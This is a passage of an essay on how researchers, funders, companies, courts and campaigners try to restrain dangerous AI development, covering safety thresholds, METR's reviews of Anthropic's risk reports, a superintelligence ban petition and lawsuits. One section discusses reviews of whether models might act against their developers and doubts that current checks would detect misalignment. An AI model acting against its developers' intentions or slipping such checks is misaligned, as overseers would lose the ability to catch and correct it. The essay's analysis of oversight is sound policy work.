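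Funders, and researchers in the fields they stop favouring, bear most of the burden, but funding defences partly answers the replaceability argument. If defences against a harmful tool are five years away, getting them ready a year sooner shortens the period of exposure by as much as delaying the tool by a year would. A rival could undo the delay by releasing its own version, but the defences would still be ready early. The funder does have to check that nobody else was about to pay for them.

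Clean energy is the most familiar precedent. Subsidies helped cut the price of solar panels by about 90% during the 2010s, and the world now builds far more of them than expected. Yet world coal use reached a record in 2024, so a good substitute alone doesn't eliminate a dangerous technology. Solar power was also an easy case because it was clearly cleaner than coal.

In AI it is often hard to tell whether research improves safety or just makes models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of making models truthful, which sounds like a safety goal. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, judging its own certainty better or being more honest, and knowing more simply makes it more capable. Training a model on users' preferences also makes it more capable, since users prefer smarter models.

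They propose measuring a method's effect on both general capability and safety. Suppose that among ordinary image classifiers, each extra percentage point of accuracy comes with an extra half point on a test of spotting unfamiliar images, a useful safety feature. A new method raises accuracy by 10 points and the safety score by 6. The accuracy gain would normally bring 5 of those 6 points, so the method has added only one. A second method raises the safety score by 4 points without changing accuracy. It has added more to safety than the first, but a funder who looked only at safety scores would reward the first.

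These measurements do not capture effects outside the model. No test of accuracy in 2017 could have shown that learning from human feedback would help make ChatGPT a success and draw investors into the field. Even plainly protective work can be misused. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees wanted DNA predictions for screening orders, but the same predictions might also help someone design a pathogen. Funders could begin with work that has little offensive use, such as repairing old software or improving air filters in hospitals. That would leave undecided the hard cases, which make up much of AI research.

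Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study them. They say safety researchers have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can rely on the rest of the field to produce more capable systems. This advice is sensible for one researcher but less satisfying as a policy for the whole field, because it assumes that other people will keep building.

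### Treating a refusal as a result

A researcher who decides against building something usually has nothing to publish. In 2021 a large group of researchers, mostly at Stanford, wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long report on general-purpose models such as GPT-3. Its short section on when not to build treats declining to build a model as an option for developers, alongside choices about how to train and release it.

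Designers had been discussing this for a decade. Papers on how people use computers customarily ended with "implications for design". In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Eric Baumer and Six Silberman argued that sometimes the right implication is to design nothing. They suggested asking whether a simpler approach would work as well, whether the technology would cause more trouble than the situation it was meant to improve, and whether it would solve the real problem or only a version of it that a computer can handle. James Pierce's *Undesigning Technology* (2012) went further and considered how designers might deliberately limit or remove technology.

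Baumer and Silberman's questions would have raised three objections to the student's plan to recognise people by their walk. A nurse with a stopwatch can already measure how fast a patient walks. Police might use the program against protesters, and that harm could easily outweigh its value to a hospital. Computers can match video clips, but the hospital probably wants to know why the patient is getting worse.

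To change what researchers choose to build, somebody has to reward decisions not to build. A conference could accept papers in which a team shows that a project was feasible and explains why it stopped, and hiring committees could count such papers. The team would give up the system and whatever it would have earned, and the conference would have less room for other papers. A refusal can appear in one of the most prestigious journals, since *Science* published the case against creating mirror life. But that case came from established scientists and concerned a danger to all life. A doctoral student who turned down an ordinary surveillance project would probably struggle to publish even a workshop paper about it.

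Rewards for declining risky projects are easy to exploit, because researchers can claim credit for declining a project they could never have completed. Reviewers would therefore want proof that the project was feasible, but better proof would also be more useful to someone with fewer scruples. A funder might avoid this problem by reviewing the evidence in confidence and publishing only the fact that a team had stopped. That would work for a few dangerous projects a year, though the team's colleagues would have to admire the decision without seeing the evidence behind it.

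### Conditions for continuing

Under their safety frameworks, AI companies list dangerous abilities, set thresholds for them, test their models and say which safeguards they need once a model crosses a threshold. In principle this strongly constrains which projects a company chooses, because a bad test result can stop it from training the model it most wants to train.

How much a policy constrains a company depends on who can change it. Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped the company's promise to pause alone. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy includes a risk report every three to six months, a roadmap of safety work, and points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a big advance in capabilities. Anthropic also lists precautions it wants every developer to be required to take, but doesn't promise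 to take them all itself. Because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, thezvi calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. By August, when it published its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Better evidence can justify such changes, but outsiders need to be able to tell whether it does in each case.

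The company and its customers bear the burden. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. He also said that its filters against biological misuse block enough legitimate work that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei was defending his company, but the burdens he described are specific, and the race model would predict that rivals take advantage of them. However, these examples, like OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model, concern release and use. They don't show that a threshold has kept Anthropic from training anything.

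A developer that sets its own thresholds also judges whether it has crossed them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed some of these judgements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

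That is a poor basis for trusting the next judgement, even though this one was probably correct. If the models are safe mostly because they can't do enough damage, the reassurance weakens as they improve. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, which made the review a weaker check. To its credit, the company let the criticism appear without redactions.

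METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger, but they mean that Anthropic may have failed to notice when its models crossed the threshold.

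METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a response published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, and if so, a public audit of this threshold would itself speed up the race.

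Vague thresholds make the problem worse. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it decided the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputed this because METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times with a similar internal model. He agreed with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons but complained that nobody knew what result would have changed it. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work they did with the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but Anthropic hadn't said how many days would be too many.

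A promise to stop at a precise threshold also needs to say who must prove whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose a company promises to stop when AI doubles the speed of its research. METR's estimate, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was roughly a doubling, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Given that estimate, the company would continue if it may do so until someone proves it has crossed the line, but would stop if it must do so unless it can prove it hasn't.

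### Reversing the burden of proof

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to put that burden on developers. The signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and numbered more than 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

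Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the proposal, said it only required adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. Medicine already puts the burden of proof on drug companies rather than patients, by requiring companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

The institute also published a national US poll. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That conclusion is too strong, because people can oppose unregulated development without wanting development to stop. The 64% figure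 is better evidence, though a campaigning organisation commissioned the poll and respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a cautious statement.

Developers would lose directly, and so would anyone who might have benefited from the systems they didn't build. The hardest objection is that the condition may be impossible to meet. Drug companies can run small trials before they sell a drug to millions of people, but if Anthropic is right that some dangers appear only in systems close to human ability, scientists can't agree that superintelligence is safe until someone has built systems close to it. The signatories' wording would let developers study any system short of superintelligence. But nobody knows exactly where that threshold is, and a company whose AI does much of its research might cross it accidentally during a training run.

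On November 12, 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs said the companies knew there was no reliable way to control their systems, CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They asked for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

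The suit is based on California's law against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computers. To sue under this law, an organisation must show that it has lost money or property. The four non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna.

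Courts normally make people pay for harm after they cause it, and the prospect of paying makes people careful. That doesn't work if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. The complaint cites a filing in which Anthropic said that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is probably the plaintiffs' best argument for acting before harm occurs.

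The order the plaintiffs want would be hard to apply. A new model may be better at biology and worse at programming than the old one, and a judge would have to decide whether it is "more capable". Each company could also go as far as its own best model, so the order would preserve the current leader's advantage. It would do nothing about Chinese developers. Winning the order might also discourage candour, because the plaintiffs rely heavily on what executives have said about the dangers. If such statements help to win an injunction, company lawyers will advise executives to be less candid. That could weaken risk reports and self-assessments, which depend on candour.

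Some state governments have asked for narrower orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The next month, eight states sued OpenAI, asking among other things for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's condition is easier to meet, since a company can admit an inspector much sooner than it can prove that a model shares human values. As one would expect from a company that fears its rivals, OpenAI's spokesman replied that policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

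### Matching the proposal to the cause

Self-assessment makes most sense if the problem is a permissive norm. Researchers who never ask whether they should build something might choose differently if a form made them ask, and a journal that published refusals would show them that their colleagues approved of refusing. Neither measure would do much to restrain a company that knows the danger but keeps going because of its rivals. The case for funding protective technology depends less on which explanation is right, because defences help whether curiosity or competition produced the threat.

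Company thresholds do not fit neatly under either of the two explanations. A developer might sincerely want to stop at a certain point and write the rule down before the pressure to continue builds. But if competition is the main cause of risk, that pressure is greatest just when the rule applies, and the developer can still abandon the rule. Binding rules address this problem because they apply to rivals too. A court order to slow down would also protect the companies from the accusation that they had agreed among themselves to do so, which subscribers made in a lawsuit against them in September.

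Rules may not be enough if the cause is cultural. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, argued that people need to look deeper than specific rules or laws and talk about culture. thezvi, who quotes Robinson in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, also wants laws, but doubts that anyone can write rules that determined people can't game.

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* gives a rough idea of how rules and culture might work together. What the companies expect of each other matters only while an unsafe winner's chance of losing everything is between about 52% and 92%, and above that range they play safe regardless. Suppose the chance is 40%. A change of culture achieves nothing there, because a company that expects its rival to be careful still does better by being careless. Now add an inspector who catches an unsafe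 winner with probability *q* and takes away everything it has won. The winner's chance of losing everything becomes

1 − 0.6 × (1 − *q*).

This passes 52% when *q* is 0.2, and 92% only when *q* is about 0.87. Enforcement alone would make companies safe only if the inspector caught nearly nine unsafe winners in ten. Catching slightly more than one in five would be enough if the companies also expected each other to be careful. The figures are only illustrative, because real companies have more than two strategies and real inspectors make mistakes, but a better norm may have no effect without a rule, and a fairly weak rule may be enough.
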